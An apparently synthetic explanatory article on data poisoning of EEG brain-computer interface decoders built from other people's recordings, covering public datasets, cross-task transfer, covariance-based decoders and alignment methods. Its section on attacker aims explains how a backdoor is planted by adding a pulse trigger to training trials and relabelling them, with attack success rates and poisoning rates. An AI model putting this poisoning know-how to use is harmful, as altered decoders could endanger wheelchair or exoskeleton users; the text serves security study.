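# Data poisoning when a model is trained on other people's data with different labels

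## Background: decoders trained on other people's brain recordings

A brain-computer interface (BCI) turns brain activity into commands for a device, such as a wheelchair, an exoskeleton or a typing program. Most non-surgical BCIs use electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages on the scalp through electrodes. A trained model, the decoder, assigns each new stretch of signal to a class, and the device carries out the command tied to that class. Training a decoder takes labelled examples. Collecting them from every new user is slow, so researchers often reuse recordings from other people, and occasionally from people who performed different mental tasks. Data poisoning means altering training data to change how the trained model behaves. Anyone who can alter the reused recordings or their labels can therefore influence a decoder that someone else will rely on.

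### Trials, labels and the calibration session

A common way to control a BCI is motor imagery, in which the user imagines moving a body part. He and Wu (2019) explain in *Different Set Domain Adaptation for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that imagining a movement of the hands, feet or tongue changes the rhythms of the brain areas involved, and that a decoder can tell the movements apart by those changes. The user needs no flashing light or other outside stimulus.

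An EEG trial is a few seconds of scalp voltage from several electrodes, recorded while a person performs one task or sees one stimulus. In the recordings that He and Wu used, a cross appeared on a screen, and two seconds later an arrow told the person which movement to imagine. The arrow stayed for four seconds, and the next trial began two seconds after it disappeared. He and Wu kept only the recording from 0.5 to 3.5 seconds after the arrow appeared. With 22 electrodes and 100 readings per second, each trial is a grid of 22 by 300 numbers.

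The label of a trial records which arrow was shown, which is not always what the person did. If someone's attention wandered during a left-hand cue, the trial is still marked "left hand". A label's meaning can also be stored separately from the label. Berlin BCI's *Data sets 1*, which describes a public dataset from a Berlin research group, gives each label as −1 or 1 and the class names in a separate field, so the classes are easy to swap by accident. In BCI Competition IV, a contest in decoding brain recordings, one competitor swapped the two signs in his entry and noticed only after the organisers had released the true labels. Correcting the signs cut his mean squared error from 0.692 to 0.475, according to the organisers' results page, Berlin BCI's *BCI Competition IV*. The mistake affected his contest entry and not any training data, but he was a specialist who had worked with the signals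 and he still missed it.

A decoder that works for one person often works badly for the next. *Revisiting Euclidean Alignment for Transfer Learning in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Wu, 2025) notes that different people can respond to the same stimulus in significantly different ways, and that one person's responses can change from session to session. The signal is also weak, and muscle activity and eye blinks easily contaminate it. In one contest, entrants decoded recordings of nine people imagining four movements, and the organisers scored entries by kappa, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The winning team averaged 0.57, but its scores for individual people ran from 0.27 to 0.77, or from about 45% to about 83% correct if the four classes are equally frequent. The entrants had labelled recordings from each of the nine people to train on, so a decoder trained only on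 other people's data starts at a disadvantage.

For this reason a new user normally sits through a calibration session, following cues while the system records labelled trials. Berlin BCI's *Data set IVa*, the description of a dataset from an earlier contest, calls this measurement "boring". In one of the Berlin datasets, each participant contributed 200 labelled trials, which take about 27 minutes at eight seconds each, not counting breaks or fitting the electrode cap. For a patient who tires quickly, that may be a large part of the useful time in a day.

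"Calibration" also has an unrelated meaning in machine learning. Confidence calibration is how closely a model's predicted probabilities match how often it is right. If a decoder assigns a probability of 80% to each of a hundred classifications, about eighty should be correct. A long calibration session does not guarantee this, because a decoder can classify most trials correctly and still assign probabilities that are far too high.

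### Reusing recordings across people and across tasks

Suppose a user wants to control a wheelchair by imagining foot movements to go forward and tongue movements to stop, but the only recordings available for reuse come from people who imagined moving their left or right hand. The target user is the person the decoder is being built for, and the source subjects are the people whose labelled trials are used to train it. Using data or knowledge from source subjects so that the target user has to supply less data is a form of transfer learning.

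The difficulty of the transfer depends partly on the label space, the set of classes a dataset's labels can take. The table lists the main cases for a source dataset with two hand classes.

| Relation of the label spaces | Source classes | Target user's classes | What the decoder must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | left hand, right hand | left hand, right hand | Assign each trial to one of the shared classes |
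| Partly overlapping | left hand, right hand | right hand, tongue | Choose between right hand and tongue, with no source trials of tongue imagery |
| Wholly different | left hand, right hand | feet, tongue | Choose between feet and tongue, with no source trials of either |
| Open-set | left hand, right hand | left hand, right hand, anything else | Recognise the hand classes and mark everything else "unknown" |

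An open-set decoder would not help the wheelchair user, because it could correctly mark every foot and tongue trial as unknown and the wheelchair would never move. He and Wu therefore treat the partly overlapping and wholly different cases as a separate problem, which they call different set domain adaptation. In this problem, the source and target classes are both known but differ, and the decoder has to name the actual class of each of the target user's trials. In an easier case, the target user's classes are a subset of the source classes.

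He and Wu simulated the wheelchair user's situation with a public dataset in which every participant had imagined moving the left hand, right hand, feet and tongue. They used the left-hand and right-hand trials of eight people, 1,152 in all, to train a decoder for the feet and tongue trials of the ninth, and repeated this with each person as the target user. The target user supplied a few labelled trials. With one labelled trial per class and no adjustment of the source data, their two classifiers reached average accuracies of 54% and 55%, where guessing gives 50%. Label alignment, their method of pairing each source class with a target class and shifting the source trials to match, raised this to 56% and 59%. Other ways of splitting the four movements into two pairs gave higher accuracies, up to 72% with alignment. Hand recordings therefore help somewhat with decoding feet and tongue, but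 the accuracy with one labelled trial per class is too low to steer a wheelchair safely.

Transfer between people who perform the same task has been studied for far longer and gives better results. Wu reports 81.6% accuracy at distinguishing imagined left-hand and right-hand movements for a new user who supplied no labelled trials. This figure is only loosely comparable with He and Wu's, because the dataset and classifier differ. The recordings behind it also have a problem, described below.

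Few studies examine transfer between tasks. In *Active Poisoning*, Jiang, Meng and colleagues (2024) call it "difficult and rarely studied" in EEG-based BCIs and knew of only one earlier work on it, by He and Wu. They add an experiment in which an attacker poisons the source data while the label spaces partly overlap. Anyone judging the security of a decoder transferred between tasks therefore has little direct evidence and has to rely on experiments with identical label spaces.

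### The two BCI Competition IV datasets

He and Wu used two motor-imagery datasets from BCI Competition IV, as did Jiang and colleagues. These datasets are used often, partly because the organisers put them online as open data.

Dataset 2a comes from Graz University of Technology. *Data sets*, BNCI Horizon 2020's online repository, lists nine participants, 22 EEG channels and three channels that track eye movements. The four classes are left hand, right hand, both feet and tongue. Each person recorded a training session and an evaluation session on different days. He and Wu used only the training session, which has 288 trials per person, 72 for each class.

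Splitting this dataset by class creates a mismatch in labels and little else, because the source subjects and the target user wore the same kind of cap and followed the same cues in the same laboratory. Someone who downloads one group's hand recordings to help a patient in another clinic would face differences in equipment, cues and setting as well as labels. He and Wu came closer to that situation in another test, which used dataset 1 as the source and the feet and tongue trials of dataset 2a as the target. The electrodes differed in number and position, so they selected the source electrodes nearest to the target ones.

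Dataset 1 has 59 channels and two classes per participant, chosen from left hand, right hand and foot. Four healthy participants took part, according to *Review of the BCI Competition IV* (Tangermann, Müller and colleagues, 2012). The other three "subjects", c, d and e, are artificially generated signals, according to the results page. The organisers included them to find out whether decoding methods perform alike on simulated and real EEG. He and Wu wrongly describe the dataset as recordings of seven healthy subjects, and Wu repeats the error.

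Wu's 81.6% accuracy is an average over subjects 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7, the ones who imagined moving both hands. If those numbers follow the organisers' letters from a to g, three of the five are simulations. The simulations may be easier to decode, because the best contest entry had a mean squared error of 0.281 on them, against 0.382 for the best entry on the human recordings. An average over such a mixture is weak evidence of how well a decoder transfers between people.

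Jiang and colleagues describe dataset 1 as left hand against right hand from seven subjects, but according to He and Wu, two of the seven imagined left hand and feet. Either Jiang and colleagues used fewer than seven recordings, or some of their "right hand" trials are really foot trials. It is unclear from their description which is true. The second possibility would be an unintended label mismatch, which is easy to produce because the storage format uses the number 1 for each person's second class, whatever that class was.

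The organisers also invited competitors to guess which recordings were artificial. Sixteen did, and two of them got the answer right. Eight more found two of the three simulations, though one of these eight also called a real recording artificial. The contest did not test whether people can detect tampering, and competitors had little reason to try hard on this question. Even so, the results suggest that inspecting the signals is a poor way to establish where a recording came from.

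### What a poisoner may want

The attacker may only want to lower the decoder's overall accuracy. Swapping the labels on some of the hand recordings could do this, making the wheelchair user's device confuse "forward" and "stop" more often. An ordinary accuracy test would probably reveal the fault, but because the starting accuracy is only 50 to 60 percent, the tester might blame the difficulty of the transfer.

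An attacker may instead want the decoder to make errors only on chosen inputs, such as one user's trials or trials with some natural feature, and to handle everything else as before. The attacker doesn't need to add anything to the signal while the device is in use. An accuracy test catches such an attack only if the test set includes the chosen inputs.

The last aim is to plant a backdoor, which makes the decoder give a chosen output when a particular signal, the trigger, is present but leaves its behaviour on ordinary inputs nearly unchanged. The attacker adds the trigger to some training trials and relabels them with the class they want the decoder to output. Jiang and colleagues used a faint, regularly repeating pulse as the trigger. Papers on backdoors usually call the chosen output the "target class", which is easy to confuse with the target user, so "attacker's class" is a safer name.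 For the wheelchair user, the attacker's class might be "feet", so an attempt to stop would come out as a command to go forward when the pulse was present. Jiang and colleagues tested only backdoors, so experiments on the other two aims would have to come from elsewhere.

They quote an earlier warning from their own group that a malfunctioning wheelchair or exoskeleton could do anything from confusing and frustrating its user to putting the user in physical danger. Their own evidence comes from a laboratory demonstration in which they added the pulse to stored recordings by computer, and they did not test it on anyone using a wheelchair. The recordings consist of trials with known start times, whereas Tangermann and colleagues stress that a practical BCI must also recognise when its user is resting and intends no command. Poisoning the training data is also only one way to attack such a system.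 In *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods*, a review of BCI security, Bagley, Rose and colleagues (2026) also cover tampering with hardware, built-in software and wireless links, and judge that security research lags well behind what the devices can do.

### Measuring an attack

Three numbers describe most poisoning experiments, and a small example is enough to define them. The wheelchair user completes ten test trials, imagining tongue movements (stop) in eight and foot movements (forward) in two. The attacker's class is "feet".

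Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on each class. If the decoder, given clean trials, gets six of the eight tongue trials and both foot trials right, its plain accuracy is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Its balanced accuracy is the average of 75% and 100%, or 87.5%. A decoder that always predicted "tongue" would also have a plain accuracy of 80%, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, which is chance level for two classes.

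The attack success rate (ASR) is calculated only from trials outside the attacker's class that the decoder classified correctly without the trigger. It is the share of these that the decoder assigns to the attacker's class once the trigger is added. Six tongue trials qualify here. If the trigger turns three of them into "feet", the ASR is 3 out of 6, or 50%. The two tongue trials that the decoder had already classified as "feet" do not count, because the trigger did not cause those errors. Counting them would give 5 out of 8, or 62.5%.

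Adding a pulse to the signal can change the answer of even a decoder trained on clean data, so a poisoned decoder's attack success rate (ASR) needs to be compared with a clean decoder's. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, the clean decoders' ASR was mostly close to zero, but it reached 12.5% for one combination of model and dataset. A backdoor is successful when the poisoned decoder has a much higher ASR than the clean decoder but a similar balanced accuracy.

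The poisoning rate is the share of the training data (all source trials) that the attacker altered. He and Wu's transfer from hands to feet and tongue used 1,152 source trials, so a rate of 5% would mean about 58 altered trials. One source subject contributed 144 trials, so an attacker who controlled a single person's recordings could reach that rate.

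## Turning recordings into covariance matrices and classifying them

Each trial that He and Wu cut from dataset 2a contains 6,600 voltage readings. That is far too many for a classifier to learn a separate weight for each when a person supplies only a few dozen trials per class. Many decoders therefore start from the trial's covariance matrix, a table of how much each electrode's signal varies and how it varies with every other electrode's signal. For 22 electrodes, this table has 253 distinct entries.

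### From a trial to a covariance matrix

Each trial is a matrix X, with one row per electrode and one column per time sample. A band-pass filter first removes frequencies outside a chosen range, which also leaves each row with an average close to zero. The covariance matrix is then C = XXᵀ, where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped. Each entry of C is the sum, over all samples, of the product of two electrodes' readings. He and Wu use this form. Other researchers also divide by the number of samples, which matters when trials differ in length.

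Suppose a trial has two electrodes, one on each side of the head, and four samples. The left electrode reads 1, −1, 2, −2 and the right electrode reads 1, −1, 0, 0. Squaring the left readings and adding them gives 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 10, and doing the same for the right readings gives 2. Multiplying each left reading by the right reading from the same sample and adding the products gives 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2. The first row of C is therefore 10, 2 and the second row is 2, 2.

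The matrix is symmetric because left times right equals right times left. It is also positive definite, which means that every weighted combination of the electrodes has positive power. For instance, subtracting the right electrode from the left gives 0, 0, 2, −2, which has a power of 8. The entries of C give the same figure: 10 − 2 × 2 + 2 = 8. The matrix fails to be positive definite only if some combination of electrodes is zero at every sample, which does happen in practice.

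The diagonal entries measure power, and imagined movement changes power over particular parts of the scalp. Imagining a right-hand movement typically weakens certain rhythms over the left side of the head. Davis (2026), in *Bayesian Complete-Pooling in Cross-Subject Classification for Motor Imagery Electroencephalogram*, places these rhythms between 8 and 30 Hz. If this halves the left electrode's voltages in the example, its power falls from 10 to 2.5, the shared entry falls from 2 to 1, and the right electrode's power stays at 2. A decoder can use these entries alone to distinguish the two trials.

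Rearranging the time samples leaves C unchanged, so the matrix holds no information about when anything happened. This matters little when the signal is a rhythm that stays weak for several seconds, but it is a serious loss when the signal is a brief response at a fixed delay after a stimulus. Decoders for such responses therefore need an extra step.

### Distances and means

The Riemannian distance compares two trials' covariance matrices, P₁ and P₂, by ratios rather than by subtracting one from the other entry by entry. The eigenvalues of P₁⁻¹P₂ are the ratios of power between the two trials for particular combinations of electrodes, and the distance is the square root of the sum of their squared natural logarithms.

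Let diag(4, 1) stand for the matrix with 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The ratios between diag(1, 1) and diag(4, 1) are 4 and 1, so the distance is ln 4, or about 1.39. If a different amplifier setting doubles the first electrode's voltages, the matrices become diag(4, 1) and diag(16, 1). The ratios and the distance stay the same, but the difference between the first entries grows from 3 to 12. The distance also stays the same under any invertible linear mixing of the channels, which replaces P₁ and P₂ with WᵀP₁W and WᵀP₂W, where W is invertible. He and Wu call this property congruence invariance.

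This property suits EEG because each electrode picks up a weighted sum of many sources in the brain. *SPD domain-specific batch normalization to crack interpretable unsupervised domain adaptation in EEG* (Kobler, Hirayama and colleagues, 2022) models a trial as X = AS + N, where S holds the source signals, A the weights and N the noise. Moving the cap changes A. If the noise is small and the change is equivalent to an invertible mixing of the channels, the distances among one person's trials stay the same. But the invariance requires the same W on both matrices. Two people have different weights, so it doesn't apply to the distance between one person's trial and another's. Transfer methods such as Euclidean alignment and label alignment therefore transform each person's data first.

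Most of these decoders also need an average of many covariance matrices, and there are three common definitions:

- The arithmetic mean adds the matrices and divides by their number.
- The log-Euclidean mean takes the logarithm of each matrix (the logarithm of its eigenvalues, with its directions unchanged), averages the results and reverses the logarithm.
- The Riemannian mean, also called the Fréchet mean, is the matrix with the smallest average squared Riemannian distance to all the others.

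The arithmetic mean of diag(1, 4) and diag(100, 1) is diag(50.5, 2.5). Their log-Euclidean mean is diag(10, 2), since 10 is the square root of 1 × 100 and 2 is the square root of 4 × 1. The Riemannian mean is the same here, but it usually differs from the log-Euclidean mean when the matrices are not diagonal.

The Riemannian mean of more than two matrices generally has no direct formula. The usual algorithm, as Kobler and colleagues describe it, starts from a guess, maps every matrix into a flat space around that guess, averages there, maps the average back and repeats. He and Wu use the log-Euclidean mean because it is much easier to compute, but log-Euclidean distances are not invariant to mixing.

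If the 100 in the example came from an artefact, the logarithm reduces its effect on the mean, but it also makes the mean more sensitive to very small values. The arithmetic mean of 1 and 0.0001 is about 0.5, while averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 0.01, so a nearly dead electrode in one trial can greatly lower the average. Robust means, which limit the influence of outlying trials, are one of the defences against a bad source.

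### The decoders and what they learn from labels

**Minimum distance to mean** is the simplest of these decoders. The builder computes the mean covariance matrix of each class, usually the Riemannian mean, and the decoder assigns a new trial to the class with the nearest mean. If the class means are diag(4, 1) for left-hand imagery and diag(1, 4) for right-hand imagery, a new trial of diag(2, 1) is 0.69 from the first and 1.55 from the second, so the decoder outputs "left hand". The decoder learns only the class means, and the labels determine which trials go into each mean. *Towards Generalizable Learning Models for EEG-Based Identification of Pain Perception* (2025) describes the method as robust to outliers, but this is true only in comparison with arithmetic averaging, since a single extreme trial moved the mean from 1 to 10 in the earlier example.

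**Tangent-space decoders** turn each matrix into a list of numbers that any standard classifier can use. Covariance matrices form a curved space, and the tangent space is a flat approximation to it around one chosen point. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute a reference mean G from the training matrices, either one for everybody or one per person.
2. Replace each matrix C by G^(−1/2) C G^(−1/2), which would turn G itself into the identity matrix.
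3. Take the matrix logarithm and list the entries on and above the diagonal, multiplying the off-diagonal ones by √2 because each stands for two equal entries.
4. Train a linear classifier, such as logistic regression, on these lists.

Labels are used only in the fourth step, to fit the classifier's weights. Wrong labels therefore don't change the features, although altered recordings can still shift G. With 22 electrodes and two classes, the classifier has 253 weights, but one source subject in dataset 2a provides only 144 hand-imagery trials, so the builder has to penalise large weights or pool trials from several people.

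**Common spatial patterns (CSP)** uses labels earlier, to build the features. The builder averages the covariance matrices of each class and looks for weighted combinations of electrodes, called spatial filters, whose power differs most between the classes. If the class averages are the two matrices from the first example, the left electrode alone has 4 times as much power in one class as in the other. The best filter, the left electrode minus 0.35 times the right one, raises this ratio to 4.3. With real data, the builder keeps a few filters, six in Davis's experiments, and passes each trial through them. The logarithms of the filtered signals' variances then go to a classifier such as linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which draws a straight boundary between the classes. A wrong label can therefore distort both the filters and the boundary.

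**xDAWN** is a filtering method for evoked responses, which are brief voltage changes at a fixed delay after a stimulus. The best known is the P300, which appears roughly 300 milliseconds after a rare event a person is waiting for, such as the flash of a chosen letter in a typing program. xDAWN estimates the average response from the trials labeled as containing one, then finds the combinations of electrodes in which this response is strongest relative to the whole recording.

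LDA can classify the filtered signals directly. Alternatively, the builder can add the average response to each filtered trial as extra rows and compute the covariance matrix of the result, which restores information about timing. Suppose the average response is 0, 1, 0. Trials of 0, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 0 both have a power of 4, but multiplying each by the average response point by point and summing gives 2 for the first and 0 for the second. The labels determine the average response, the filters and the final classifier.

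**TSMNet**, introduced by Kobler and colleagues, trains the filters, the tangent-space step and the classifier together. Two convolutional layers filter the recording over time and across electrodes. The network computes the covariance matrix of the filtered signals, reduces it to a smaller matrix with a learned projection, and raises any eigenvalue below 0.0001 to that value. The next layer keeps a separate mean for each person and session and uses it to centre the matrices from that session on the identity matrix. The network then takes the logarithm of each centred matrix and passes the result to a linear classifier.

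TSMNet learns its filters, projection, common scale and classifier weights from labeled data. The separate means are computed without labels, but they average matrices that the trained filters produce, so bad labels can change them indirectly. Kobler and colleagues also show how to convert a trained network into scalp maps of the activity it relies on. On one motor-imagery dataset, the strongest contribution came from the brain's movement areas, at the expected frequencies. Such maps could help an auditor notice a decoder that relies on eye or muscle activity, though the researchers did not try them on tampered data.

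For a new user, TSMNet computes the mean from unlabelled trials, which assumes that each class makes up the same share of everyone's data. A wheelchair user who goes forward far more often than they stop would violate this assumption. In *Geometric Deep Learning to Enhance Imbalanced Domain Adaptation in EEG*, Li, Kawanabe and Kobler (2024) made the rarest class a fifth as frequent as the most common one and reversed the proportions between source and target. Rebalancing the classes during training raised balanced accuracy on new people by 8.3 percentage points over the original TSMNet. The gain varied widely across people, with a standard deviation of 12.9 points.

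### Accuracy on new people

The alternatives to these decoders are convolutional networks, which learn filters directly from the voltage readings, and pretrained EEG models. A pretrained model learns from a large collection of recordings, mostly without task labels, before the builder fine-tunes it on labelled trials.

In *EEG-FM-Compass*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 12 pretrained models with older methods on 13 datasets. In one test, they trained each decoder on all but one person and tested it on the person left out. The table gives balanced accuracies from that test for five datasets. Guessing would score 25% on the first dataset and 50% on the rest. EEGNet is a small convolutional network.

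| Dataset and task | Classical decoder | EEGNet | Best general-purpose pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNCI2014001 (dataset 2a), four imagined movements | CSP with LDA: 38.2% | 45.0% | CBraMod: 53.0% |
| BNCI2014004, left or right hand | CSP with LDA: 73.2% | 76.4% | Neuro-GPT: 77.7% |
| BNCI2015001, right hand or feet | CSP with LDA: 56.4% | 63.4% | LaBraM: 64.1% |
| BNCI2014009, P300 | xDAWN with LDA: 65.1% | 78.4% | CBraMod: 77.3% |
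| BNCI2014008, P300 | xDAWN with LDA: 58.7% | 72.3% | CBraMod: 69.9% |

The classical decoders come last on all five datasets. The last column somewhat overstates how well a pretrained model would do in practice, because it reports the best score on each dataset, and someone building a system would have to choose a model before testing. Even so, EEGNet beats the best of these pretrained models on both P300 datasets and comes within two points of it on two of the three imagery datasets.

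The ranking changes when the decoder trains on the target user's own data. When trained on 30% of one session, CSP with LDA reached 60.6% on dataset 2a, compared with 50.2% for EEGNet and 50.3% for CBraMod. CSP evidently works well with little data, and its poor result on new people is probably due largely to differences between people.

*Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) is more favourable to pretraining. It compared 30 pretrained models with 25 other methods on 57 tasks, and the pretrained models did better on most. But compared with training the same networks from scratch, pretraining added 8.2 percentage points on average when all the labelled training data were available, and only 0.4 points with 2% of them. A new user with a handful of labelled trials is closer to the second case, unless labelled source trials from the same task make up for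 the shortage.

Benchmarks may disagree partly because researchers test differently. *Matched-Input Estimates Differ in Sign Across Architectures* (2026) notes that some published results on dataset 2a split a single session at random, which is easier than training on one day and testing on another. Pretrained models and specialised decoders also often receive differently filtered input, so preprocessing may explain part of the difference in their scores.

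Neither of the two large benchmarks settles which covariance-based decoder to use. Liu and colleagues included CSP and xDAWN, but not a tangent-space decoder, minimum distance to mean or TSMNet. Only one of Chen and colleagues' 25 baselines was a traditional method, and it was neither CSP nor a tangent-space decoder. *Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG* (2026) calls covariance-based classifiers among the most reliable for small EEG datasets, but it is summarizing earlier literature.

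Davis quotes scores from one such earlier study, averaged over ten datasets of left-hand and right-hand imagery. The scores are areas under the ROC curve, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Tangent-space features with logistic regression scored 81.5, the convolutional network ShallowConvNet 78.0 and CSP with LDA 77.6. Each decoder was trained and tested within one session of one person, so the ranking may not hold across people. Davis's own experiments test decoders on new people, using 20 datasets, but they compare each decoder with a Bayesian version of itself.

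The 2022 paper is still the best evidence that TSMNet works on new people. Across five imagery datasets and 138 people, TSMNet was the only transfer method that significantly narrowed the gap to a decoder trained on the person's own recordings. The comparison predates most of today's pretrained models, and TSMNet's developers ran it themselves.

On the available evidence, a pretrained model or a convolutional network is likely to work better for a new user than plain CSP or xDAWN, but how either compares with a good tangent-space decoder is still unknown. Energy use may also matter to an auditor who wants to retrain a decoder many times, for example leaving out one source subject each time. In Davis's measurements, training a tangent-space decoder with logistic regression used a median of 1.2 watt-hours, and training ShallowConvNet used 13.1.

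### When the matrices are unreliable

A covariance matrix cannot have more non-zero eigenvalues than the trial has time samples. Filtering also makes neighbouring samples resemble each other, so 300 samples contain fewer than 300 independent values per electrode. By a standard rule of thumb, three seconds of signal in a band 22 Hz wide contain only about 2 × 3 × 22 = 132. That is six times the number of electrodes in dataset 2a, but barely more than the 128 electrodes in two of Davis's datasets. When the number of independent values is so close to the number of electrodes, the smallest eigenvalues are estimated as much too small, and taking the logarithm exaggerates the error.

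To deal with this, Davis kept only electrodes over the movement areas, at most 33, and used shrinkage, which blends each covariance matrix with a multiple of the identity matrix. For example, a 2×2 matrix whose entries are all 4 has eigenvalues of 8 and 0. Blending in 10% of diag(4, 4) leaves the diagonal at 4 and lowers the other two entries to 3.6. The eigenvalues become 7.6 and 0.4, which makes the matrix usable.

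A covariance matrix with an eigenvalue of exactly zero is singular, and recording for longer does not always fix this. Many laboratories subtract the average of all electrodes from each one, which makes the electrodes sum to zero at every sample. Filling in a broken electrode from its neighbours and removing eye activity by subtracting an estimated component have a similar effect. A singular matrix has no logarithm, and it also lacks the inverse square root that Euclidean alignment needs.

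The software may not report an error, because rounding often leaves a tiny number in place of the zero eigenvalue. The natural logarithm of 10⁻¹⁵ is about −34.5, whereas a fourfold change in power from imagined movement changes the logarithm by only 1.39. If one source dataset has had its average subtracted and another has not, this difference in processing can outweigh all other differences between them. Counting the non-zero eigenvalues of each source dataset is a useful check before combining the datasets.

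The usual remedies are to drop an electrode, project the data onto fewer dimensions or apply shrinkage. Shrinkage adds the same amount to every electrode's power, whatever the electrode's scale, so distances computed afterwards are no longer exactly invariant to mixing.

Artefacts cause a different kind of error. A blink with ten times the voltage of the brain signal has a hundred times its power. Filtering to 8–30 Hz removes most of a blink, which is slow, but leaves much of the muscle activity. Evoked responses are slow too, so a decoder built on xDAWN has to keep the frequencies where blinks are strongest. *Cross-Subject and Cross-Montage EEG transfer learning with Individual Tangent Space Alignment* (2025) attributes CSP's sensitivity to noise to its dependence on covariance matrices. Minimum distance to mean and tangent-space decoders also depend on them. Shrinkage does not protect against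 artefacts either, since Davis notes that the formula he used to set its strength is sensitive to outliers.

Artefacts are hardest to notice when they correlate with the label. If people glance towards the arrow that tells them which hand to imagine moving, their eye movements predict the label, and a decoder can score well by detecting the glance. Testing on other trials from the same dataset will not expose the problem, because those trials contain the same glances.

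## Matching the label sets and aligning each source to the target user

Different people's covariance matrices are not directly comparable, so the builder transforms each person's data before pooling trials from several source subjects. If the source subjects performed different tasks from the target user, the builder must also decide which source class stands in for which target class.

### Giving everyone the same average covariance

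He and Wu (2018), in *Transfer Learning for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, introduced Euclidean alignment (EA), which transforms each person's trials so that their average covariance matrix becomes the identity matrix. For N trials, the average before the transformation is

R̄ = (X₁X₁ᵀ + X₂X₂ᵀ + … + X_N X_Nᵀ) / N.

Multiplying every trial by a matrix W changes this average to WR̄Wᵀ. Setting W to R̄^(−1/2) turns the average into the identity matrix, because R̄^(−1/2) R̄ R̄^(−1/2) = I. EA therefore replaces each trial X with R̄^(−1/2)X. If one person's average is diag(4, 1), EA halves the first electrode's voltages and leaves the second electrode's unchanged. If another person's average is diag(100, 25), EA divides the voltages by 10 and 5. Both averages become diag(1, 1).

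Euclidean alignment (EA) multiplies all of a person's trials by the same matrix, so the Riemannian distances among them stay the same. EA uses no labels and outputs an EEG recording, which the builder can pass to any decoder. An older method, Riemannian alignment, transforms only the covariance matrices, and for P300 responses it needs labelled trials from the new user.

Other matrices would also turn the average into the identity, because rotating the channels afterwards leaves an identity matrix unchanged. EA therefore cannot correct a rotation between two people's data. In practice, EA seems to keep the channels roughly in place. Wu plotted the transformation matrices of five subjects from dataset 1, and each electrode remained the largest contributor to its own transformed channel.

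Wu recommends applying EA after the band-pass filter and before any spatial filters. He supports this with a test of EEGNet on hand imagery, where accuracy was 49.3% on unprocessed signals, 48.0% with EA alone and 66.3% with filtering followed by EA. He did not run EEGNet with filtering alone, so the test does not show how much of the gain came from EA. His best pipeline, which reached 81.6%, also subtracts the average of all electrodes before EA. This makes R̄ singular, so anyone copying the pipeline should drop an electrode or use a pseudo-inverse.

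Wu also lists published results for 13 kinds of BCI task, with gains from EA of up to 28 percentage points and no failures, though the lack of failures may partly reflect which results people publish. His own earlier experiments with different label sets include exceptions to his claim that reducing the differences between people "always benefits" transfer.

### Why EA ignores the classes

A person's average covariance matrix is a weighted average of their class means. It lies halfway between the left-hand and right-hand means for a source subject with equal numbers of trials for each hand, and halfway between the feet and tongue means for the wheelchair user. EA moves both people's averages to the identity matrix, but it doesn't match the directions in which their classes lie from that average.

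Suppose a source subject's class means are diag(1, 4) for left hand and diag(4, 1) for right hand, and the target user's are diag(4, 1) for feet and diag(1, 4) for tongue. Both people have an average of diag(2.5, 2.5), so EA divides every matrix by 2.5. The left-hand and tongue means both become diag(0.4, 1.6). If the builder has paired left hand with feet, the decoder learns to label diag(0.4, 1.6) as "feet" and classifies a typical foot trial as "tongue". The opposite pairing would give the right answer for both classes. Without any labelled trials from the target user, the builder cannot tell which pairing is right.

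With two classes, swapping the label pairing reverses almost every prediction. A decoder that reaches 64% with EA under one pairing would score about 36% under the other, so choosing the pairing at random would give an expected accuracy of 50%.

The blend also depends on how often each class occurs. *SPDIM* (Li and Kawanabe, 2024) shows that Riemannian alignment methods can make decoders generalise worse when class proportions differ between people or days.

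### Label alignment, step by step

He and Wu later developed label alignment (LA), which moves each source class separately. It needs unlabelled trials from the target user and labels for a few of them. The procedure is as follows:

1. Compute the covariance matrix of each of the target user's trials.
2. Group these matrices into k clusters with k-medoids clustering, using the Riemannian distance.
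3. Label the k medoids, the trials at the centres of the clusters.
4. Average the labelled matrices of each class m to estimate the target class mean, C_T,m.
5. Pair each source class with a target class.
6. For each source subject, compute the mean of each class, C_S,m, and the matrix A_m = C_T,m^(1/2) C_S,m^(−1/2).
7. Multiply every source trial in class m by A_m and give it the label of the paired target class.
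8. Pool the transformed source trials with the labelled target trials and train the decoder.

A medoid is the member of a cluster with the smallest total distance to the other members. Among trials with powers of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, the medoid is the trial with a power of 3, whereas the mean power is 22. Medoids are therefore less likely than randomly chosen trials to be badly contaminated. The clustering also takes little computing time. In one of He and Wu's tests, LA increased the average computing time from 2.20 to 2.37 seconds on a laptop.

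In the earlier example, left hand has a source mean of diag(1, 4), and the paired class, feet, has a target mean of diag(4, 1). The square root of the target mean is diag(2, 1), and the inverse square root of the source mean is diag(1, 0.5). Their product is A = diag(2, 0.5). A doubles the first electrode's voltages, which raises its power from 1 to 4, and halves the second's, which lowers its power from 4 to 1. The transformed left-hand mean therefore matches the feet mean, diag(4, 1). For right hand and tongue, the matrix is diag(0.5, 2). The decoder now learns the correct location for both classes, although EA with the same pairing got both wrong.

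The means also coincide in the general case:

A_m C_S,m A_mᵀ = C_T,m^(1/2) C_S,m^(−1/2) C_S,m C_S,m^(−1/2) C_T,m^(1/2) = C_T,m.

This calculation transforms the source mean. With arithmetic or Riemannian means, averaging the transformed trials gives exactly the same matrix. He and Wu use log-Euclidean means, for which the two match only approximately unless the matrices share eigenvectors, as diagonal matrices do. Wu's later description of LA uses arithmetic means.

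LA leaves the target user's trials unchanged. Choosing the matrix A_m requires knowing a trial's class, which is what the decoder has to predict for a new target trial.

If the medoids don't cover every target class, He and Wu use EA instead. They call this case rare but don't report how often it happened. With two classes of 72 trials each, two randomly chosen trials would share a label about half the time. With three classes, three random trials would miss at least one class about 77% of the time. With so few medoids, the fallback can be rare only if the clusters follow the classes closely, which is doubtful for tasks that the final decoder can barely tell apart.

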